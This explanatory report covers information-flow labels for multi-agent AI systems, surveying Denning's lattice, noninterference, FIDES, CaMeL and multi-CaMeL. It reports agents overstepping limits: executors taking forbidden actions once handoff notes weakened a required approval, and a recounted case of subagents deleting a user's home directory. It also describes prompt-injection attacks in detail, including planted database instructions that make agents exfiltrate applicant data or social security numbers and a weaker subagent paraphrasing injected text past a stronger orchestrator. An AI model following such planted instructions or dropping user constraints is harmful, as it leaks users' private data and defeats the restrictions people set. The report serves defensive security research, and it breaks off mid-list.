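# Can restriction labels follow subtasks when an AI system decomposes work?

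## What is a restriction label, and what happens to it when an agent splits a task?

A restriction label is a machine-readable mark on data that records who may read the data, how far to trust it, or both. Computer security has used these labels for about fifty years, at first to keep classified information out of unclassified files. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data, carrying them along as programs copy and combine the data, and checking them before an action takes effect.

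AI agents have given the technique a new use. An agent reads files, messages and web pages for its user and acts on them. It often splits a large job into subtasks for other agents. A restriction on the original job, such as "only Ana and Ben may read this", has to hold for every subtask. Whether it holds depends largely on what one agent passes to the next.

### Agents, subagents and the prompt between them

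*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a model that works on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. The tools are software functions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. The model cannot run them itself. In the loop that *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes, the application sends the model the conversation so far, and the model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. The application can then run the requested tool and append the result to the conversation, and the loop starts again. The conversation is the model's context, a single string of text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results.

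Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise three documents and mail the summary to her colleague Cara. The first is a salary file that only Ana and Ben may read. The second is a project memo that Ana, Ben and Cara may all read. The third is a public web page, which anybody could have written.

A single agent could open all three and write the summary. On bigger jobs, the context fills up or the work goes faster in parallel, so an orchestrator (the agent that splits the task) hands the pieces to subagents. Here, one subagent might summarize the salary file, another the memo and another the web page. The orchestrator would then merge the results and send the email.

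The salary subagent usually has only the information about Ben and Cara that the orchestrator wrote to it. In the developer kit from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh conversation. The main agent passes it only a plain-language prompt and gets back only its final message. LangChain, which makes agent software, uses the same default. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes "isolated" subagents that receive only the supervisor's description of the task. Nous Research's manual page *Subagent Delegation* describes a similar system, in which each child agent gets a fresh conversation and returns a summary.

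Anthropic and LangChain also offer a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. A fork keeps the wording of Ana's restriction, if she stated one. It also gets everything else the parent has read, so a fork that needs only the web page may get the salaries too.

A restriction can therefore reach an ordinary subagent either because someone writes it into the prompt or because the surrounding software passes it on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, but two of them start without the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users keep standing instructions. Those two still receive a limit set in the permission settings, but they receive one written in CLAUDE.md only if the parent repeats it.

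Permission rules, which cover what an agent may do, are more settled than marks on the data itself. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project, which maintains a common standard for connecting models to tools, still listed trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal together after finding gaps in the protocol while using it in production.

### How restrictions get lost in ordinary language

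If the prompt carries the restriction, the orchestrator's wording matters a lot. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured this with invented office tasks, each with a condition that forbids some action until somebody resolves it. In one task, a vendor summary may not leave the company without a security review, and the approval is missing. A reviewing model with the full record spots the problem. Another model call then writes a handoff note, and an executor that sees the note but not the underlying policy picks an action. The reviewer found the condition in all 1,296 runs, so any loss of the condition happened after the review.

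When the handoff carried the condition directly, none of the notes weakened it and no executor took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or dropped the condition, and executors took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When notes left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, fewer of them weakened or dropped the condition (76.7%), but executors took the forbidden action more often (60.8% of runs). The notes often still mentioned the approval. For example, a note might describe it as a formality, and the executor would acknowledge that it was missing and ask to send anyway.

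The repair results are more useful for understanding labels. With no repair, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding an explicit stop mark to the note, as an unambiguous status field, reduced that to zero, while adding only a description of the missing prerequisite reduced it to 73.4%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary delegation goes wrong. Sun and colleagues chose handoffs that made the condition hard to preserve, and they told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. In a related comparison, a mild reminder to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the notes were as damaged as before, so the next reader of the same note would face the same problem.

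A single agent can also lose a restriction. When a context grows too long, software replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, a paper on building personal agents, warn that a summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on, and that later reasoning then builds on the error without any sign of trouble. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effects of shortening the context and omitting the constraints separately. Agents never lost control, in the paper's sense, when they had the full context or a shortened one that kept the constraints, but they did in 87% of runs when the shortened context left the constraints out.

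One developer, in an interview for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), described an agent that spawned several thousand subagents, which overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. This is a single person's account, but *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the general pattern "constraint drift", the loss of a safety constraint's practical force over the course of a run.

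The data leaks along with the rules about it. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran five models through 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and business. They found sensitive fields that the task did not require in 27.2% of final outputs and 68.8% of messages between agents. In one hospital workflow, the scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary sensitive data, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

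The models in that test (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others) are now old, and a message between two agents in the same system is not yet a disclosure to an outsider. Still, checking only the final output would have missed the medical record.

Better models and prompts would presumably lower all of these numbers, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain why that would not satisfy security engineers. A rule that exists only in a model's instructions or training holds with some probability, which depends on the input. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend enforcing rules in conventional software around the model, and there is already a theory of how such software can enforce rules about data.

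### Denning's lattice

Restricting who may open a file does not control who learns its contents. If Ben may open the salary file, he can copy a figure into a memo that Cara reads, and he has broken no rule about opening files. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* pointed out that most access control systems had this gap because they controlled immediate access to an object but not where the information went next.

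Her model gives every object (a file, a variable, a user) a security class, which this report calls a label. A → B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B. The relation has to be transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C, because the information could get there in two permitted steps anyway.

The central operation combines labels. For any two labels A and B there is a label A ⊕ B, their join, with these properties:

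- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

The upper line makes the join at least as restrictive as each ingredient, and the lower line keeps it from being any stricter than necessary. Labels ordered in this way, with a join for every pair, form a lattice. (A full lattice also has a mirror-image operation, which agents rarely need.) The security condition is then short. Suppose a program computes a value f(a₁, …, aₙ) from n labelled inputs. The value may flow into an object b only if

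label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b).

The condition is the same for every f, whether the program adds the inputs, sorts them or writes text about them. This makes the model attractive for a component as hard to analyse as a language model.

Because the join must be no stricter than necessary, any object that may receive a and b separately may also receive them together. A lattice therefore cannot express that two facts are harmless separately but harmful together. This gap matters for decomposition attacks, in which somebody splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable.

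The simplest lattice is a ranking, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, where the join of two labels is the higher one. Microsoft's Copilot assistant already works this way. When it writes a document from several labelled files, the new document gets the highest-priority label among them.

Costa and colleagues use the set of authorised readers as the label, which works a little differently from a ranking. The join is the intersection of the sets, since only people who may read every source may read the mixture. If an agent combines a file for Ana and Ben with a file for Ben and Cara, the result is labelled for Ben alone, a label neither source had. With a ranking, the result would have to take one of the two original labels, so either Ana or Cara could read it without being authorised to read both files.

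### Why Ana's mail does not go out

Anyone may read the web page, but it might make the agent do something harmful. Instructions and documents sit in the same string of text, so a model may obey a sentence in a document as though its user had written it, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone could hide an instruction in the web page to forward Ana's latest email to a stranger.

Agents need some of the instructions they find in documents, so filtering out all of them would not be a good answer. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

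Labels can record where the text came from. The usual scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted, and the join of the two is untrusted: one doubtful ingredient spoils the mixture. This is integrity, while the list of readers is confidentiality, and a complete label is a pair of the two. Ana's documents then look like this:

- salary file: readers Ana and Ben; trusted
- project memo: readers Ana, Ben and Cara; trusted
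- web page: readers everyone; untrusted

Her own request counts as trusted and public, so it changes nothing. Once the agent has read all three documents, the label of its context is the join:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ everyone = {Ana, Ben}

trusted ⊕ trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted

Whatever the model writes next inherits this label: readers Ana and Ben, untrusted. (Denning's model allows for both fixed labels and labels that change with an object's contents. Cara's mailbox has a fixed one, while the agent's context has one that changes with every document.)

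The mail tool is a sink, a point where data leaves the system or takes effect, and labels do their work there. Costa and colleagues propose two checks before a tool call. One requires that everybody who will receive the data be among its permitted readers. The other applies to consequential actions, and requires that the decision to act and the arguments of the call both be trusted. Ana's mail fails both. Cara is not in {Ana, Ben}, and the agent composed the mail in an untrusted context. Varying what the agent has read shows the two checks working separately, if sending mail counts as consequential:

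| The agent has read | Label of its context | Mail to Cara | Mail to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| memo | Ana, Ben, Cara; trusted | allowed | allowed |
| memo, salary file | Ana, Ben; trusted | blocked (reader) | allowed |
| memo, web page | Ana, Ben, Cara; untrusted | blocked (trust) | blocked (trust) |
| all three | Ana, Ben; untrusted | blocked (both) | blocked (trust) |

Neither check depends on the wording of the mail, so even a clever injection that changes what the model writes cannot make the software add Cara to a list of readers. Costa and colleagues note that the check on readers limits the harm even on its own. An injected instruction might still get the agent to send Ben a misleading summary, but the salaries could not go to Cara.

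The main drawback of ignoring wording is that the checks block the mail even if the summary never mentions pay. Over a long job, they block more and more harmless actions, a problem called label creep. Ana might also have every right to tell Cara the total payroll, so a usable system needs some way for her to authorize that, which is called declassification.

Now suppose the job is split among subagents. The salary subagent's context has the label "readers Ana and Ben", and it returns two sentences about pay to the orchestrator. If the software attaches the label to that message, the orchestrator's context takes on the restriction and the check on Cara works as before. If the sentences arrive without the label, the orchestrator's context is labeled no more restrictively than the memo, and the check lets the salaries through to Cara even though the join and the check both worked correctly.

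*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same kind of failure with a credential. A user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues a credential marked only "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver to anyone.

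### Noninterference as the yardstick

A check at the mail tool stops particular messages, but judging whether a whole system keeps information secret requires a definition of secrecy. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition. It calls one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

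Formally, let w be the full sequence of commands that all users give a system, and let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G removed. Group G does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w, the system shows u the same output after w as after p(w), so u cannot tell from the output whether G gave any commands.

For secrets in data, the same idea becomes a comparison of two runs of the agent that differ only in the figures in the salary file. Cara must see the same thing in both, including whether she gets any mail and what it says. If Ana's agent invites Cara to a budget meeting only when the payroll exceeds some limit, Cara can learn something about salaries from the invitation, even though it contains no salary.

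Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too strict for agents. Enforcing it would essentially mean that once an agent had called a tool that may read secret data, it could no longer call any tool whose effects outsiders might observe. Their system aims for a weaker guarantee that covers data the agent passes along but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Noninterference is still a useful standard for judging such compromises.

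### Three kinds of restriction

Ana's example involves limits on who may read data and on what may influence an action. People also limit what an agent may do and for what purpose. They might tell it to buy only one item, to send nothing before the security review, or to use the salary file only for the budget. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish information-flow policies, which govern how data may be used and released once an agent has it, from action policies, which constrain what the agent may do.

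The distinction matters when a task splits, because only some kinds of restriction can be copied to every subtask without changing their effect. An orchestrator can attach "readers Ana and Ben" or "untrusted" to the work of five subagents, and the label means the same thing in each place. Copying "buy one item" can raise the total allowed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission for a single purchase that delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. Preventing this requires a shared count, which a label on the data doesn't contain. Before buying, an agent must check the count and reserve a purchase in one indivisible step.

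A check on readers also can't enforce limits on purpose. Ben may read the salary file, so an email to Ben passes the check whether he wants the figures for the budget or to settle a grudge. The data, recipient and label are the same in both cases, so the system needs a separate record of what the task is for to tell them apart.

*DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, keeps such a record. Each agent holds a grant with separate entries for the purpose of its work, the data labels it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations, or sinks, it may send data to. For example, an orchestrator with a grant to summarise a confidential contract can create a helper that may only format the summary and reply to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address to the helper's destinations, the software refuses before the helper receives any work.

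## How can a label pass through a language model?

In an ordinary program, software can track labels line by line. If a line computes `total = salary + bonus`, then `total` gets the join of the labels on `salary` and `bonus`, and every other variable keeps its label. Tracking labels through a language model is much harder because the model computes each new token (a word or part of a word) from all the text in its context, so any part of the input may have affected any part of the output. The salary file might have influenced a sentence about the project memo, and nobody can rule that out by reading the sentence.

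The safe rule is therefore to give everything a model writes the context label, which is the label of its whole conversation, as in the earlier example of Ana's agent. Costa and colleagues adopt this rule and admit that it may be stricter than necessary. Some researchers try to loosen it by estimating which inputs influenced an answer.

### One agent under the safe rule

Under this rule, the order in which Ana's agent works matters a lot. If it mails Cara a summary of the memo before opening anything else, the mail passes both checks, but the same mail fails both if the agent writes it after reading all three documents, because a join can only make the context label more restrictive.

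The rule applies even to details that Ana supplied herself. The model writes the whole tool call, including the choice of tool and the arguments, so the whole call gets the context label. Cara's address was in Ana's trusted request, but once the model has read the web page, its copy of the address counts as untrusted, even when it is obviously right. An injected instruction could have replaced the address, and the rule does not distinguish a faithful copy from a substitute.

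GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has an experimental mode that tracks labels. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the agent keeps a single label for its context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to later calls.

### Two models instead of one

Most of the trouble comes from letting the model that chooses the actions read the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an alternative he proposed two years earlier, the "Dual LLM" pattern. A planning model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$email-summary-1`, which the planning model can use in a request to display or send an answer without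 receiving its contents.

An injected instruction then reaches only a model that cannot act on it. But CaMeL's developers, whose system is one of the two described below, pointed out a flaw in Willison's original pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. If an attacker can write in the notes, though, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the document to the wrong person even though it followed the plan.

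Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data passed to those actions. FIDES and CaMeL both address this by adding labels to individual values.

### FIDES: hide the result, keep its label

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. It keeps the usual agent loop, but the surrounding software labels each message, tool result, tool call and call argument.

The software compares each new result's label with the context label. If adding the result would make the context label more restrictive, the software puts the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the result. The comparison can run field by field, so the model might see an email's date but not its body.

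The planning model can use a variable in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to a tool unopened, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables in the question.
- It can inspect the variable, which brings the contents into the conversation and their label into the context label.

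Before each tool call, the software checks the label on the decision to make the call separately from the labels on the arguments. A rule for mail can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body.

In Ana's case, all three documents go into variables, since each is more restrictive than her public, trusted request. The planning model asks for a summary of the three and gets back a variable with the label "readers Ana and Ben; untrusted". It then tries to mail that variable to Cara. The decision and the address are both trusted now, because the planning model has read only Ana's request. The mail still fails the check on readers, as it should. Other mails do better than before:

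| Mail, after the agent has opened all three documents | Single context label | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of all three, to Cara | blocked | blocked (reader) |
| Summary of all three, to Ben | blocked (trust) | allowed |
| Summary of memo and web page, to Cara | blocked | allowed |

The last row shows the main benefit. The agent has opened the salary file, but the salaries do not restrict that summary because they are in their own variable and were not used to produce it.

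The web page can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions to produce an empty summary, which the quarantined model might follow. A rule that required trusted text in the body would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate summary of a web page.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden data before it can continue. FIDES lets it ask a question whose answer must be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software enforces the form by restricting which tokens the quarantined model can produce. It also adds the form of the answer to the label, in an order that reflects how much information each form can carry:

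yes/no → fixed list → free text

A rule can then accept an untrusted yes or no as grounds for an action while refusing untrusted free text. An attacker who controls the document can flip the answer, but a single bit is too small to hold an instruction. The limit applies to each question separately, so twenty yes/no questions could let through up to twenty bits.

### CaMeL: write the whole program first

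CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, goes further in separating planning from data. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool has run. For Ana's job it might write:

```
salaries = read_file("salaries")
memo = read_file("project memo")
page = fetch_page("project web page")
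summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", salaries, memo, page)
send_mail(to="Cara", body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. It also records which values each one was derived from, for example that `summary` depends on `salaries`. At each tool call, it passes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

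The last line of Ana's program fails under a policy on readers. If the planning model had left `salaries` out of the fourth line, the mail would go through. In the attack on Bob's document, the same records show that the address came from the meeting notes, so a policy can block sending anything to that address or require the user's approval first.

The program can contain branches, such as "if the emails contain a meeting request, create a calendar event". Untrusted data may then influence which branch runs, so some room for attack remains, but the data cannot add a line to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

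A model that plans before seeing any data has to know the format of tool results in advance, because the program it writes must parse them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of the output to every tool in their tests. They consider this a small job that developers do once per set of tools. That seems fair for a fixed set, but less so for an agent that keeps encountering new tools.

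CaMeL also checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a program that fails a check on its last line may already have sent messages or changed files. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to catch some of these failures before any tool runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It leaves facts that emerge only during the run, such as the actual list of readers, to CaMeL's own checks.

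### When the next step depends on the data

Whether hiding data hurts an agent depends on the task. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the possible contents of the user's mailbox, files and so on, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the contents are d. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for all of them:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every d in D.

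Otherwise it is data-dependent.

"Send Ben my three latest emails" is data-independent because the agent reads and sends the three emails whatever they contain. "Send Ben a summary of my three latest emails" is data-independent too, as long as a quarantined model can write the summary. In principle, the agent can do both tasks just as well with the emails hidden from the planning model, since that model would have made the same calls anyway.

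The task "If one of my emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent because the agent must learn something about the emails to decide whether to create an event or stop. FIDES can handle this by asking a yes/no question, inspecting the answer, and then having the quarantined model extract the details into another variable for the calendar tool. CaMeL can handle it with an `if` statement.

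A request to complete today's tasks from a to-do list is much harder. The list determines which tools the agent needs, and a planner can hardly prepare a branch for everything a list might contain. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observe in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that both designs struggle when untrusted data specify the actions. FIDES can read the list, but doing so makes its context untrusted, and the checks then block consequential actions. CaMeL's planning model cannot read the list.

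A prompt injection also needs an agent to do what a file says, so this limitation is not necessarily a flaw in the designs. If both files are labeled "untrusted", the agent cannot use the label to tell Ana's to-do list from an attacker's, so it has to stop unless somebody vouches for the list.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an extreme case, because every click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model write out responses to many possible situations, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The resulting programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on ordinary office tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance, which is a big loss but a smaller one than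 one might expect when the planner never sees the screen.

### What hiding costs in practice

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 harmless user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. It also has about 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger. A tester plants instructions for one of these goals in data that the agent will read during a user task. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

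Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner, which is an ordinary agent loop with a single context label. With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's own scoring still counted a few successes. Costa and colleagues examined these by hand and excluded them, for example because the checks had blocked the call or because the attack only changed some wording in the reply.)

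FIDES therefore adds nothing to the checks as far as stopping these attacks goes. What it adds is completed tasks. The following percentages are for user tasks without an attack, averaged over the four settings:

| Model | Checks | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | off | 84.3 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | on | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| o1 | off | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| o1 | on | 44.4 | 60.8 |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 more with o1, a reasoning model. With checks off, it completed fewer tasks because the model has trouble handling variables. Costa and colleagues report a loss of 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 with o1.

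Most of the drop in completed tasks comes from the checks, and FIDES recovers part of it. Even with o1, an agent completed about 61% of tasks with protection, compared with 84% without it.

The travel tasks were an exception. With GPT-4o and checks on, the basic planner completed 73% of them and FIDES 41%. Many of these tasks need only tools that the rules allow in an untrusted context, so hiding the data had little benefit, and the model often mishandled the variables. In banking and Slack, where more than 40% of the tasks are data-dependent, many failures were by design. For example, the checks blocked several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

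Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data won't have a list of future attacks. Costa and colleagues also left out the enforced answer forms, which most AgentDojo tasks did not need, so the experiment doesn't test the idea of trusting a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data.

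A comparison with an unprotected agent may also be unfair to FIDES, since many real agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts the AgentDojo tasks that agents finished without human approval. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval. Adding labels, and asking only when a call failed a check, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the labels and rules, reached 59.1%. On this measure labels save people work, though the comparison assumes that they would otherwise approve every consequential action.

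Developers of rival defences have measured CaMeL's performance. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) ran it on AgentDojo with four models and saw no successful attacks. With Qwen3-max, CaMeL completed 43.1% of harmless tasks, against 66.3% for the unprotected agent. With Llama 3.3-70B, the figures were 37.1% and 59.8%. CaMeL also took about 13 times as long as the unprotected agent on the tasks they timed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks.

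Developers of competing systems have little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, so its true performance loss may be smaller than they report. Stronger models probably reduce the loss too. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in multi-agent systems and found smaller losses with the strongest models they tried.

The zero attack success rates on AgentDojo are weaker evidence for labels than they once were, because a model may now resist the attacks without them. In the multi-agent version of the benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. They warn against reading this as general robustness, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in a large test.

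Results are more mixed on harder benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tried CaMeL with Qwen3-max on AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many records in a long task. Attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time, down from 76.3% without a defence. On MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, CaMeL cut the rate from 38.1% to 12.3%. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover attacks like those in MCPTox.

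### What Microsoft's Agent Framework includes

FIDES is now also part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft describes the feature in its documentation as experimental and available only in Python. A developer turns it on with one configuration object, and the software then labels content, hides untrusted results in variables and checks each tool call.

Each label marks content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity" (a level for things like passwords and personal data). When the software combines labels, it takes the more restrictive value on each scale. A developer can set a tool to refuse untrusted contexts, or limit the confidentiality level it accepts. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user, depending on the settings.

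Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so marks its context as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment.

These labels would not be enough for Ana. The salary file and the memo would both be labeled "private", so a mail tool that accepts private data would send either to Cara. Ana needs lists of readers, as in the original FIDES design. Microsoft has released a separate experimental gateway that supports such lists for tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

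If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this secure by default, and it does protect against prompt injection, but it can expose secrets. The contents of an unlabelled salary file would count as public, so a tool that checks only confidentiality would accept them.

Microsoft's documentation has little on subagents. The quarantined model answers one question at a time and has no tools. Microsoft describes quarantined subagents that work over several turns as "doable but not in this release". The documentation gives no rule for labelling a request that one agent writes to another.

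## Do labels survive when one agent hands a subtask to another?

A rule for labelling requests matters because agents usually write to each other in plain language, and an agent that receives a request treats it as though a user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data away from each agent's own planning model. One agent can correctly handle a piece of text as untrusted data and then put it in a request, where the next agent's planning model reads it as a trusted instruction. They call this boundary laundering.

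### Three protected agents and a successful attack

Their example has three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the quarantined model. An orchestrator takes the user's request, a database agent runs queries, and a notification agent sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all job applicants. Somebody has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the same information to an outside address.

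Before any agent has read anything, the orchestrator's planning model writes a program much like this:

```
applicants = database_agent("Retrieve all job applicant information")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", applicants)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The first two lines work as CaMeL intends, and the applicants' data stays hidden from both planning models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the orchestrator and the database agent followed the same programs with and without the planted instruction.

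The third line joins the summary to the request. CaMeL allows this because the orchestrator treats the notification agent as a tool, and a tool call may contain untrusted data unless a policy forbids it. The notification agent's planning model then treats the whole string as its user's instruction. Without the planted text, the model wrote a program that sends one Slack message, but with it the model added a second step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

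The orchestrator's software had a record that the summary came from the database, but the request was a single string with no place for that record. A policy could forbid untrusted text in requests to other agents, but that policy would also stop the legitimate summary from reaching Julie.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also make a general claim about systems in which the agents form a tree. Each agent can call its children as tools, and each child treats its parent as its user. Such a system has control-flow integrity if all its tool calls follow a plan determined only by trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions.

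The claim is that a tree with at least two agents, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, lacks this property even if every agent has it individually. It rests on an assumption about how flexible the agents are:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools, some request makes the agent call the first and then pass the second something that depends on the result. The two may be the same tool, and either may be another agent.

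General-purpose agents almost certainly meet both conditions. Any agent that has the untrusted tool also has a parent or a child, since the tree contains at least two agents.

Suppose an agent has a child agent and can call a tool that returns untrusted data. Some request will make the parent call the tool and then send the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child plans from that instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

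If an agent has a parent, the parent can ask it to call a tool and return the result. The parent can then send a second instruction that depends on that result, so the agent's second plan depends on untrusted data. This can happen with just an orchestrator and one web agent, when the orchestrator asks the agent to fetch a page and then to follow up on what came back.

The proof shows that at least one request creates the weakness, not that every request does or that a model will obey the planted text. The claim also wouldn't apply to a system whose agents sent each other only fixed messages, but then no agent could tell another what it had found, which is much of the reason to delegate.

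*AgentRFC* (2026), a study of the protocols that agents use to communicate, warns that security properties can hold for each protocol alone but fail when a system combines several. For example, one protocol may require the user's consent for a sensitive operation, but the same operation may reach the service through another protocol that has no consent step.

### What individual protection does stop

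Protecting each agent still blocks attacks that have to take over the agent that reads the planted text. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack on an unprotected system with the same three roles. Its database had a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when a privileged user made the request.

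The attacker can't open the private table, so she plants an instruction in the public one. When a privileged user asks a harmless question that leads the database agent to read the planted text, the agent fetches the private numbers and tells the orchestrator to have them emailed out. The access control works correctly throughout, because this user is allowed to open the private table.

Four of the five models that Naik and colleagues tested leaked the numbers at least once. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, an attack succeeded about once in 4 to 9 queries, depending on the database and on how much the attacker knew about it. No attack worked when Claude Sonnet 4 ran all three agents, but when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the two subagents, attacks succeeded about once in 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the suspicious wording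 no longer reached Sonnet 4. An orchestrator that resists these attacks when it runs every agent therefore can't be relied on to catch them when they come through a weaker subagent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt this system with CaMeL on each agent, and none of their five attack attempts succeeded. Five is a small number, but CaMeL's design explains the result. The attack needs the database agent to add a query after reading the public table, and by then CaMeL's planning model has already written the program. The attack on the applicant database doesn't need an added query, because it changes the notification agent's plan instead.

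### multi-CaMeL: separate the request from the data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a repair called multi-CaMeL, which divides each request from one agent to another into two parts. The `message` is the instruction that the child's planning model reads. The `variables` are named values that the child can use without showing them to its planning model.

Suppose Ana's orchestrator has subagents for reading files, fetching web pages and sending mail. Once the first two have returned her three documents, the rest of its program might be:

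```
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", salaries, memo, page)
mail_agent(
    message="Mail the text in 'summary' to Cara",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The call then goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator's interpreter checks that `message` doesn't depend on the output of any tool. Here it is a fixed sentence, so the call can proceed. If the program had joined the summary to the sentence, the interpreter would have refused.
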